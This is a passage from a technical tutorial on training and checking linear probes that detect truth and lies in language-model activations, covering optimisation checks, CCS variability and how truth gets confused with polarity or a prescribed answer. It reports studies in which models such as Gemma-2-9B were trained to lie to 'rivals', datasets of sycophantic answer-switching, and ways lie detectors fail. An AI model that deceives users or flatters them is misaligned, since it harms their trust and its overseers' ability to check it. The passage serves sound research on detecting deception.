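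A tie between the linear probe and a larger one means that extra flexibility isn't the easiest fix at the current number of labels. The tie is good evidence that linear probes are sufficient if there are tens of thousands of labels, the scores are well below 1, and the larger probe can learn a nonlinear pattern planted in the same activations. Without these conditions, the larger probe may have had too little data or no room to improve. The two probes can also tie because both rely on the same cue in the wording.

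A loss never shows that the simple probe had enough capacity. An MLP can reproduce any linear probe, since $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z) = z$, so its best possible training loss is at least as low. Comparing the two probes on three sets of data narrows down the cause:

| Where the larger probe first does worse | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| On the training examples | Training ended at a poor solution, or a weight penalty held the probe back. |
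| On new examples of the training kind | There are too few labels for a probe of this size. |
| Only on the target data | The labels allow several solutions, and the larger probe found one that transfers less well. |

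## Checking whether training found the best available probe

An MLP can reproduce any linear probe. If it ends training with a higher loss than a linear probe on the same examples, training failed to find a better solution that the MLP could represent. This is an optimisation failure, and adding labels or using a larger architecture is not the right way to fix it. Linear probes are much less prone to this failure than MLPs because their loss is convex.

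### Why a linear probe can't get stuck

A loss is convex if, at any point between two sets of weights, it is no higher than the corresponding weighted average of their losses. Suppose training has reached weights with a loss of 0.6, but other weights have a loss of 0.2. Moving a tenth of the way towards those weights gives a loss of at most $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.56$. Smaller steps in that direction also lower the loss, so training can't get stuck at 0.6.

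The logistic-regression loss is convex, and it stays convex with a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ on the weights. You can even measure how far training is from the minimum without knowing the minimum. Let $L$ be the average training loss plus the penalty, $L^*$ its lowest possible value, and $g$ the gradient at the final weights, which lists how fast $L$ changes with each weight. If the penalty also covers the bias $b$, then

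$$L - L^* \le \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{2\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a gradient of length 0.001, the loss is within 0.00005 of the minimum. With a gradient of length 0.05, it could be as much as 0.125 above the minimum.

Training can still stop too early, often because the inputs are badly scaled. Suppose two numbers in the activation have standard deviations of 100 and 1. Near the start of training, the loss's curvature is 10,000 times greater along the first number's weight than along the second's. Gradient descent is then unstable at step sizes above about 0.0008, and at that step size the second weight needs about 3,500 steps to cover half the distance to its best value. Dividing each number by its standard deviation removes the problem. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) instead clips outliers and rescales every activation to the same length, which also discards any information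 in the length.

The penalty can also be too strong, in which case training still converges, but to a probe with weights too small to fit the labels. It is easy to set too strong a penalty by accident because software packages define the penalty differently. In scikit-learn, a Python library, the setting $C$ corresponds to $\lambda = 1/(Cn)$ for $n$ examples, so the same $C$ gives a penalty 1,000 times weaker with 100,000 examples than with 100.

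Without a penalty on the weights, a small gradient is weak evidence that training has found the best probe. A linear probe can nearly always fit every label when there are fewer examples than activation dimensions. Once it does, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss further, and the gradient shrinks towards zero while the probe's direction is still changing.

### Why other probes can

An MLP needs only two hidden units to reproduce a linear probe's score $z$, as $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z)$. Swapping the two units changes the weights but not the function. If you average the two sets of weights, every weight becomes zero and the probe gives every statement the same score. The loss isn't convex in the weights, because this averaged probe has a higher loss than the two good probes it came from.

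An attention probe learns which tokens to attend to and how to read them at the same time. If it starts with the wrong tokens, it may learn to extract the little useful information they contain, which reduces the benefit of shifting attention to others. CCS usually trains a linear probe, but its loss isn't convex. Reversing the signs of a perfectly consistent probe's weights and bias leaves the loss unchanged, but averaging the two versions gives every statement a score of 0.5, which the loss penalizes because it rewards confidence as well as consistency.

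### Parity: enough data and capacity, but no learning

In the parity task, each input is a string of $d$ bits, and the label says whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer of $10d$ units on this task. A layer of $3d/2$ units can compute the label for any subset. Even so, at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing within a reasonable training time.

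The data easily determine the answer. Whitney and colleagues note that Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving simultaneous equations, recovers the subset from $d$ linearly independent examples. With three bits, let $s_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ is in the subset and 0 otherwise:

| Input | Label | Equation (odd = 1, even = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | odd | $s_1 + s_2 = 1$ |
| 011 | odd | $s_2 + s_3 = 1$ |
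| 111 | even | $s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0$ |

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives $s_3 = 1$, since $-1$ and $1$ are both odd. The second equation then gives $s_2 = 0$, and the first gives $s_1 = 1$. For 30 bits, about 32 random examples are enough on average if every label is correct.

Gradient training fails because the gradient contains almost no information about which subset is correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if the subset is chosen at random from $d$ bits, the variance of the gradient across possible subsets is at most $G^2/2^d$, where $G$ measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. At 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically no larger than $G/33{,}000$. A wider or deeper network doesn't help unless it raises $G$ enormously.

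The limit applies to ordinary gradient training but not to every variant. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent on small batches can learn parities in a reasonable number of steps if the starting weights are carefully chosen.

The product $h_1 h_2$, which separated true from false statements when some contained "not", is the parity of two bits written as $+1$ and $-1$. An MLP can easily learn the parity of two bits, so the difficulty of learning parity is unlikely to explain why an MLP fails on simple negation. It is a more plausible explanation if the label depends on many features at once.

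Labels for the intermediate features can help in such cases. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to look at several images of lines and predict whether the number of upward-sloping lines was odd or even. Networks trained only on the final label learned much more slowly as images were added, and eventually made no progress in 20,000 steps. Networks that were also trained on labels for each line's slope learned the task well in 2,500 steps. For truth probes, you could train one probe to detect negation and another to judge the statement with the negation removed, then combine them. If the combination fits training examples that a single MLP couldn't, the MLP had enough capacity and its training failed.

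### Seven checks

Most of these checks compare training losses, because a low test score can also come from too few labels or from a change in the data.

The first things to check are the gradient and the training loss at the end of training. If the loss is still falling, the probe needs more training. If a linear probe has a gradient near zero and a high loss, training has found about the best linear probe for its objective, and either the penalty is too strong or no linear probe fits the labels. An MLP with the same gradient and loss may be stuck at a poor solution.

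The next check is to minimise the same loss with a second solver. L-BFGS, a common choice for logistic regression, estimates the curvature of the loss, so it is less affected by bad scaling than plain gradient descent. If it reaches a clearly lower loss, the first solver failed to find the minimum. If both reach the same loss on a linear probe, optimisation is very unlikely to be the problem. For probes that minimise squared error, a formula gives the exact optimum. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) solves its linear decoders this way, so the optimiser cannot explain poor results.

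The next check is to train the probe from many random starting weights on the same data. A regularized linear probe should end up the same every time, and any visible difference means that training hasn't converged. With an MLP, a wide spread in final training loss shows that some runs stopped at worse solutions than others. If the training losses agree but the scores on new data differ, several different probes fit the training labels about equally well.

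The random seed should change only the starting weights. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), each seed of a three-seed replication sets both the starting weights and the split into training and test data. This suits its aim of measuring total variation, but it can't show how much of that variation comes from optimisation. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to recognise correct answers. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of AUROC was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models, but on transfer between datasets it was about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. These seeds also changed the data split, so the large spread isn't evidence of poor optimisation.

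The fourth check is to vary the penalty by factors of ten, and to vary the input scaling and the learning rate separately. If a weaker penalty greatly lowers the training loss, the penalty was preventing the probe from fitting the training data more closely. If changing only the learning rate does so, the problem was optimisation. Rescaling the inputs is harder to interpret because it also changes what the penalty discourages. Dividing each input by its standard deviation lets one that barely varied affect the score as much as any other for the same penalty.

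A quick test for bugs is to train the probe on 20 examples, with the regularisation penalty turned off, until it classifies them all correctly. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs can almost always do this, so failure points to a bug, a bad learning rate or identical activations with opposite labels. Success is much weaker evidence that training works, because even a network that can't learn parity can memorise 20 examples of it.

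A stronger test is to start training from a solution you already know is good. You can copy a trained linear probe into an MLP, using two hidden units as above, and continue training. If this run ends with a much lower training loss than runs from random weights, the runs from random weights got stuck. If the loss rises from the start and stays up, the step size is probably too large or the code has a bug. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* includes this test by starting its larger decoders at the linear solution.

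Starting a larger probe from the smaller probe's solution matters when the larger probe scores worse. In one test in *Refit the Probe* (2026), linear probes scored 0.560 and 0.572 at two layers of a small transformer, while MLPs scored 0.525 and 0.517. The paper concludes that restricting the probes to linear ones didn't cause its result. The evidence for that conclusion would be stronger if the MLPs had started from the linear solutions, because they didn't recover even what the linear probes had found.

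You can also start from a ceiling probe, which works on the target data, and train it on the original labels. If its weights change and the loss falls, the optimiser is working, and a different probe has a lower loss under the original labels and penalty. In the earlier toy case, the penalty would move the probe away from $(3, 0)$, the weights that tracked truth.

The last check is to plant a signal of known strength. Give each training example a random label $r$ of $+1$ or $-1$, choose a random direction $u$ of length 1, and replace each activation $h$ with

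$$h' = h + \alpha\, r\, u$$

The next step is to train the probe to predict $r$. If the original activations are roughly normally distributed along $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, a probe that reads only $u$ has an AUROC of $\Phi(\sqrt{2}\,\alpha/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Strength $\alpha$ | AUROC from reading $u$ alone |
|---|---|
| $0.5\sigma$ | 0.76 |
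| $\sigma$ | 0.92 |
| $2\sigma$ | 0.998 |

A well-trained probe can do better than one set by hand to read $u$, because it can use other directions to cancel the background variation along $u$. If its training loss is higher than the hand-set probe's, training has failed. If its training loss is lower but its AUROC on new examples is worse, it was trained on too few labels.

The planted signal should resemble the one you are looking for. To test an attention probe, you can plant the signal at a single token. To test an MLP, you can plant two independent signals and use their product as the label. Training finds a strong planted direction easily, so $\alpha$ should make the planted signal about as separable as truth is in the ceiling probe. Even then, success shows only that training can find a signal of that form and strength.

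### How much CCS varies between runs

The clearest variation between runs of a truth probe comes from CCS. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS on nine datasets with 30 random starts each, always on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. They also replaced CCS with a problem that has an exact solution. If the rows of $X_+$ and $X_-$ are the centred activations of the two halves of each contrast pair, the solution is the direction $n$ with the most negative eigenvalue $\lambda$ in

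$$\big(X_+^\top X_- + X_-^\top X_+\big)\, n = \lambda\, n$$

The eigenvalue is most negative where the two halves of a pair have large scores with opposite signs. These are some of the accuracies:

| Dataset and token | CCS, worst run | CCS, median | CCS, best run | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, answer | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| IMDB film reviews, answer | 86% | 87% | 88% | 87% |
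| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48% | 93% | 94% | 89% |
| SNLI, answer | 49% | 86% | 90% | 82% |
| COPA, answer | 51% | 55% | 68% | 53% |

One run would have been enough on the first two datasets, but on EntailmentBank and SNLI, which concern whether one statement follows from others, an unlucky run could have made it look as if the model doesn't represent truth at all. Burns and colleagues guard against this by running CCS ten times, each for 1,000 passes over the data, and keeping the run with the lowest loss.

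That works only if the truth direction has the lowest loss. Schouten and Bloem found that CCS results varied most on datasets where the pairs contrast along several directions. The task in COPA is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. The top direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, so even a perfect optimiser would have returned the wrong feature. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs. When CCS runs disagree, the first step is to compare their losses. If the inaccurate runs have higher losses, the optimiser got stuck on those runs. Otherwise, the contrast pairs don't single out truth.

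Exact solutions haven't made such probes much better. Burns and colleagues tried using the direction of greatest variance in the differences between pairs, which needs no iterative training. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, about one percentage point below CCS. Because CCS results varied, a team at EleutherAI, an AI research group, developed a method that combines labels and consistency conditions and always finds its global optimum. With its best settings, the method had an average transfer AUROC of 0.648 over all layers on the quirky models, compared with 0.63 for the difference between class averages. This suggests that optimisation wasn't the main obstacle on those models.

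### The information that CCS leaves behind

You can also test CCS by deleting its direction and training a new probe, as Moustafa and colleagues did with deception probes. On UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, deleting the CCS direction lowered the accuracy of a new CCS probe only from 92% to 91%, and accuracy was still only slightly lower after 20 rounds of deletion and retraining. But deleting just the difference between the class averages reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised linear probes to about 50%. That single direction therefore held all the linearly available information, and CCS hadn't found it.

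Even when training has found the best available probe, deleting that probe's direction can leave information about truth behind. Suppose every true statement sits at $(1, 1)$ and every false one at $(-1, -1)$. A probe that reads only the first number is perfect, but deleting that number leaves the second, so the next probe is perfect too. Deleting the direction $(1, 1)$ instead leaves nothing to separate true statements from false ones. CCS looks for a direction that classifies well, and its objective does not favour one whose removal would defeat other probes. Removing the direction found by logistic regression left about as much information behind as removing the one found by CCS.

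Deleting the difference between the average activations of true and false statements also works mostly because of algebra. Both classes then have the same average activation, so any linear probe gives them the same average score. Because the logistic loss is convex in the score, giving every statement that average score would produce an equal or lower training loss. No linear probe can therefore beat a constant guess on training loss, whatever the activations represent.

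### Different directions from the same data

Even when training works perfectly, different methods find different linear probes. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average activations of true and false statements, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations within each class, which records how their numbers vary together. Two of the methods are formulas:

$$\theta_{\text{means}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \theta_{\text{discriminant}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

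Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and truth adds $+1$ or $-1$ to the first. The topic adds the same random amount, with variance 1, to both numbers, and each also has independent noise with variance 0.1. The difference of means is then proportional to $(1, 0)$, the direction along which truth changes the activation. This direction is only 83% accurate because the topic also changes the first number. Discriminant analysis gives a direction proportional to $(1.1, -1)$, which is 99% accurate because subtracting the second number cancels most of the topic's effect.

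Suppose that on new data the topic shifts the two numbers in opposite directions. The difference of means stays at 83%, while the discriminant falls to 70%. Which one is better depends on whether the topic will affect the two numbers as it did in training.

Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression agrees with discriminant analysis when data are unlimited and both classes have the same covariance. When the dataset is finite and a linear probe can fit it perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty instead approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. That boundary depends only on the statements nearest to it, whereas discriminant analysis uses every statement.

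The choice can have large effects when researchers use the direction to change a model's output. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, then shifted activations along the probes' directions while the model judged Spanish–English translations. In the 13B model, shifting along the difference of means moved the model's judgement of false statements 77% of the way to its judgement of true ones. Shifting along the logistic regression direction moved it only 13% of the way, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. In the 70B model, the figures were 58% and 55%.

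The strength of the penalty is a choice of the same kind. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied linear probes that minimise squared error, where a formula gives the exact optimum. Along a direction in which the activations vary independently of the other directions, the weight is

$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $c$ is the covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ the variance along that direction, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the penalty. Take one direction with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, and a quiet one with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.0005, which is a typical chance value with 400 examples and a target variance of 1. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 5, so the probe points almost entirely along noise. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, they are 0.25 and 0.05.

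Emneby and colleagues found this pattern when they probed Llama-2-7B for people's years of birth. They swapped two people's activation components along the probe's direction and measured how far the predicted decade was from the one it should have moved to. The probe without a penalty had a squared error of 0.07 on its training data, compared with 0.25 for the best penalised probe. But swapping along its direction gave an error of 13.7, no better than leaving the activations unchanged, while swapping along the penalised probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1. Both probes were exact optima, so both would have passed any convergence check. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by its effect on the model's output. For a probe that only has to classify, the penalty can be chosen using a small labelled sample of the target data.

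## When the labels fit more than one feature

A probe can track the wrong feature even with plenty of labels, enough capacity and a fully converged fit. This happens when truth and some other property have the same label on every training example, which is known as aliasing. The remedy is data on which the two properties differ.

### How truth gets mixed with polarity

The best-understood case is negation. Adding a third component, for a statement's polarity (affirmative or negated), extends the two-component model that explained why probes invert in early layers:

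$$h = t\,a + t\,p\,b + p\,c$$

Here $t$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, $p$ is $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are vectors at right angles to one another. The part along $a$ is the general component, and the part along $b$ is the one that flips with negation. The part along $c$ depends only on whether the statement contains a negation.

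A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements learns $a+b$, so its score is

$$(a+b)\cdot h = t\,\lVert a\rVert^2 + t\,p\,\lVert b\rVert^2$$

If the squared lengths are 1 for $a$ and 4 for $b$, the score is $5t$ on affirmative statements and $-3t$ on negated ones:

| Statement | $t$ | $p$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −5 |
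| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 3 |

The probe's AUROC is 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones, as in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Affirmative statements alone can't reveal the problem, because $a$ and $b$ always appear in them as the same sum. The probe also scores both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, and a consistency constraint can penalise this contradiction.

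Adding a few negated statements to the training set may not fix this. If a share $q$ of the training statements is negated, and half the statements of each kind are true, the difference of means is proportional to $a + (1-2q)\,b$. This probe's score on negated statements is $t\,[1 - 4(1-2q)]$, which has the right sign only if $q$ is above 3/8, so with 10% negated statements the probe still gives them the wrong sign. Logistic regression with a weak penalty needs fewer negated statements, because its loss stays high until it fits them. With a very strong penalty, it behaves like the difference of means.

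The affirmative and negated statements also need the same proportion of true statements. Suppose three quarters of the true statements are affirmative and three quarters of the false ones are negated. The $b$ terms then cancel, but the difference of means becomes $2a + c$. If the squared length of $c$ is 4, the score is $2t + 4p$, so a false affirmative statement scores 2 and a true negated one scores only −2. On a balanced test set, the AUROC is 1 within each polarity but only 0.75 overall.

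### The polarity direction in real models

*Truth is universal* fitted almost the same equation to Llama-3-8B, but replaced $p\,c$ with a separate average for each dataset, which accounts for both topic and polarity. It estimated $a$ and $b$ from statements on all but one topic and tested each direction on the remaining topic. The $a$ direction classified both affirmative and negated statements well. The $b$ direction was accurate on affirmative statements, but its accuracy was near zero on negated ones, as the equation predicts.

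Some statements have no component along $b$. True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated along $a$ alone. Other features also coincided with truth. After both directions were removed, a linear probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, but it used a direction specific to that kind of statement.

These extra features may explain why balanced data didn't fully fix logistic regression. In some of 26 role-play scenarios, the model had a reason to lie. In one, an estate agent had to sell a house with a hidden termite problem. A classifier built on $a$, with a correction for polarity, was 95% accurate on the clear cases, compared with 79% for logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements. The test had only 49 lies and 55 honest replies.

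Poulis and colleagues argue that the pair of directions reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing, because the polarity direction fades in deeper layers. If so, negation is a problem only in some layers. But aliasing between truth and the expected answer can appear at the final layer.

### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu's secret-bit game isolates that second kind of aliasing, because the task prescribes a true answer for an ally and a false one for a rival. Each trial also sets a new code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

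| User | True bit | Prescribed answer | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | K |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | L |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal. A "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" trained on these trials therefore have the same inputs and the same labels, and are the same probe. On rival trials, the two labels are opposites. AUROC counts how many pairs of trials a score ranks correctly, and swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one. The same scores therefore satisfy

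$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

The ally-trained probe's truth AUROC of 0.006 is equivalent to a prescribed-answer AUROC of 0.994. This follows from the labels alone, whatever the model has learned. You would expect a probe for the prescribed answer to score near zero on truth, so the score isn't evidence that the model's representation of truth is hidden or lost.

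The 0.006 is an average over three runs in which Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals. Four other models that lied on nearly every rival trial had a similar gap between ally-trained probes and mixed-data probes, which train on both kinds of trial. In those models, the ally-trained probes scored between 0.000 and 0.056.

But aliasing doesn't always make a probe invert. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Their ally labels were equally ambiguous, yet the probes trained on them mostly tracked the bit, scoring 0.815 and 0.969.

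The mixed-data probe is not the ally-trained probe with its sign reversed. That would give a cosine similarity of −1 between their directions, but the similarity was 0.53 to 0.59 on four of the trained models. It also can't be a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role, because the true bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival, and no linear probe on those two features can solve this parity problem. The activations must contain other information that reveals the bit.

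The comparison shows that a linear probe can read the bit. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels, because the mixed-data probes also had more training examples.

To test whether the probe merely reads a copy of the bit from the prompt, a second version of the game makes the model work out the bit from a rule, such as whether one queue holds fewer items than another. In Gemma-2-9B, the mixed-data probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but for an inferred bit it was at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000. That delay is evidence against simple copying. In a repeat of the experiment, the ally-trained probe fell only to 0.374, and the model lied on 55% of rival trials. No model in the study both lied reliably about an inferred fact and showed a near-total inversion.

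A perfect probe also does not show that the model uses the direction the probe finds. In the fully deceptive Gemma model, shifting activations along the mixed-data probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Refitted and frozen probes can give opposite answers about whether a change of prompt makes a model hide the truth. Refitting means training a new probe under each prompt and comparing the scores, while a frozen probe is trained under one prompt and applied unchanged to the others.

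Jayabahu compared refitted and frozen probes on 15 system prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B, with varying force, how to treat rivals. The refitted probes, which were trained only on ally trials, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a frozen probe from one of the prompts scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. The refitted probes' scores alone would suggest that some prompts inverted the model's representation of the bit. But on one prompt, both probes were 100% accurate on ally trials, yet the refitted probe scored 0.080 on rival trials and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both were applied to the same activations, so the difference came entirely from the probes.

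A frozen probe can also fail on a new task when the information is still present. Jayabahu applied mixed-data probes from the game with a stated bit to the game with an inferred bit, and the AUROC fell as low as 0.282. New probes trained on the inferred-bit game reached 1.000, so the failure came from the old direction and not from missing information.

A frozen probe therefore tests whether one direction works in both conditions, and a ceiling probe tests whether the information is present at all. A probe refitted on ally trials tests neither, because each refit brings back the ambiguity.

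### One truth direction or many

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (February 2026) proposes that a model has truth directions of varying generality, from ones that work on every kind of truth to ones that work on only one kind. Some researchers have concluded from poor transfer that models have no general truth direction. The paper argues that this doesn't follow, because a model may have a general direction that training on one kind of data fails to isolate.

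Its main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the others. The paper also introduced two datasets of lies. In the sycophancy dataset, the model answered a science question, then answered it again after a self-described expert named a preferred answer. An example counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with that person. In the other, the prompt included a request to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements violated the request and counted as lies.

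Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on both datasets of lies, hardly better than guessing. A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best probe trained on a single dataset. The paper concludes that a general direction exists, even though training on one domain doesn't find it.

It is less clear what the joint probe tracks. In the dataset with the dishonest persona, the labels are the reverse of factual truth, so a probe for factual truth would have an AUROC near 0. A probe that succeeds on both this dataset and ordinary facts must also respond to the prompt's instructions. Such a probe isn't a general probe for factual truth, though it may be a general honesty probe in the paper's sense.

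The paper also found a measure that matches the pattern of transfer. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two probes but gives every dimension equal weight, including those in which the activations barely vary. The alternative, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, weights them by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

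Suppose two probes have weights $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -10)$, and the data's two coordinates have variances of 1 and 0.0001. The probes give similar scores because the second coordinate hardly varies. Their cosine similarity is +0.98 when weighted by variance, but −0.98 when unweighted. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the unweighted one.

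This is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The second probe was trained on that kind of data and classifies it almost perfectly, so a probe that agrees with it is almost always right. Computing the measure also requires labels for that kind of data to train the second probe, and you could use those labels to test the first probe directly. The measure is mainly useful for showing that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence of separate truth directions.

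To look for both general and domain-specific directions, the paper trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction and repeated the process. The first five directions each worked across all the domains. This doesn't show that there are five separate general features, since deleting a probe's direction can leave much of the same feature behind. After removing the widely shared directions, the paper trained new probes on single domains. These still worked on their own domain but were near chance on most others, which is good evidence of domain-specific features.

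The domain-specific directions also had more useful effects on the model's output. In the paper's test on 1,024 factual questions, shifting the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along these directions changed the log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's by an average of +0.05. Shifting them along the general direction changed it by an average of −0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the ratio by about 1.05 and 0.93, but they suggest that a direction that is good for detecting falsehoods can still be bad for correcting them. The general direction may have done worse because it also reflects sycophancy, while the questions were all factual.

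### The case for separate directions

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from seven question-answering tasks, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. Even the best combination of the other six directions, found using labels from the seventh task, did worse than an unconstrained probe trained on that task.

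Much of this could happen even if the tasks shared a direction, as a simple model shows. Suppose the activation in task $i$ is $t\,(g + f_i)$ plus random noise, where $g$ is common to all tasks and $f_i$ is specific to one. Let all these vectors be at right angles, with squared lengths of 1 for $g$ and 4 for each $f_i$. A difference-of-means probe for task $i$ learns $g + f_i$, and two such probes have a cosine similarity of $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. That looks almost orthogonal, though every task shares $g$. Random directions in the 3,584 dimensions used in the paper would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. No combination of six tasks' probes can reproduce $f_7$, the part specific to the seventh task, so the best combination would fall short here too.

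The paper's other evidence that the directions are orthogonal is weak. Joint training did about as well as adding up the separately trained probes, and the paper argues that adding them would have caused interference if the directions overlapped. But for difference-of-means probes and tasks of equal size, joint training gives the average of the separate directions whatever their geometry.

Testing the joint probe on new domains as the number of training domains grows would show whether the tasks share a feature $g$. With $K$ training tasks, the probe learns $g + \frac{1}{K}\sum f_i$, where the $f_i$ are specific to each task. If the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, the probe's AUROC on an unseen task would rise from 0.74 with one training task to 0.91 with 40. Without $g$, it would stay at 0.5. Success on the training domains isn't enough to show that $g$ exists, because the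 sum of the $f_i$ could separate true from false in every training task without it.

Existing results suggest that tasks partly share a representation of truth. Probes trained on six tasks still showed a large gap on the seventh, but Liu and colleagues reached about 70% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks after training on 41 datasets. A cleaner test would hold out whole domains, keep the model and labels the same, and plot the score on the held-out domains against the number of training domains.

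For four of the five truth types in the 2026 paper, the labels mark whether a statement supplied to the model is true or false. The 2025 paper instead labels the model's own answers as correct or incorrect, so its probes could also learn whether the model judges its answer to be right. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) tested probes on answers where correctness and the model's judgement clearly disagreed. Probes trained on correctness often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Lu concludes that successful transfer alone doesn't show that a probe tracks objective correctness.

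### Changing the definition of "true"

Labels can also leave a direction open because some statements are neither true nor false. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, measured how much the choice matters. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, including invented statements ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates") and fictional ones ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"). They then relabelled one of these groups as true and retrained the probe on the same activations. Over 16 models, these are the shares of genuinely true statements whose classification changed:

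| Topic | Invented statements relabelled | Fictional statements relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 5% | 1% |
| Medical uses | 12% | 1% |
| Word definitions | 41% | 8% |

Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. Fictional places appear in the models' training text, and the models represent them as a distinct group, while invented names resemble ordinary facts and are represented close to them. The invented definitions also outnumber the true ones, 3,500 to about 2,500, which probably contributes to the 41%. But the number of definitions can't explain all of the 41%, since relabelling about 2,450 fictional definitions had a much smaller effect.

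You can check your own probe with the same method. If two reasonable definitions of "true" give different classifications for the statements you care about, your choice of labels determines how those statements are classified.

### Test sets on which the targets disagree

The practical test for aliasing is to find items on which truth and its rivals have different labels, and to score one frozen probe on them:

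1. List the properties that could explain the training labels, such as the expected answer, the user's opinion, obedience to an instruction, how likely the wording is, and polarity.
2. Measure how often each property agrees with truth in the training data. At 100%, the labels can't distinguish them. At 95%, a probe that tracks the rival is 95% accurate overall and wrong on every remaining item.
3. Build test items on which that rival disagrees with truth, with equal numbers of true and false items and the other properties balanced.
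4. Fix the probe's weights, layer and token, then compute its AUROC for truth on these items. A score near 1 rules out that rival as the explanation, and a score near 0 means that the probe ranks items as the rival would. A score near 0.5 could mean a mixture of the two or neither.
5. If the probe fails, add items of this kind to its training data and test it on a different kind of disagreement.

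For lie detectors trained on instructions, step 2 needs no activations. Their labels often record whether a prompt told the model to lie, not whether it did. If the model lies at rate $d_h$ when told to be honest and $d_d$ when told to lie, and the two prompts are equally common, Jayabahu shows that the labels agree with actual lying at the rate

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_h) + d_d\big]$$

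In the secret-bit game, Llama-3.1-8B lied to rivals 12% of the time under the honest prompt and 69% under the deceptive one, so $\gamma$ was 0.785. A perfectly obedient model has a $\gamma$ of 1 and gives no items on which the labels differ. At a $\gamma$ of 0.95, you need about 500 trials to get 25 such items. With 25 items, an AUROC near chance has a standard error of about 0.12, which is small enough to detect a full inversion but not a modest bias. With 200 such items, the standard error falls to about 0.04.

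Disagreement tests have exposed serious weaknesses in existing probes, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They built three test sets, each of which sets truth against one rival:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the wrong answer becomes the more likely one.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt gives the model a character who privately holds a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", without telling it to express that belief.
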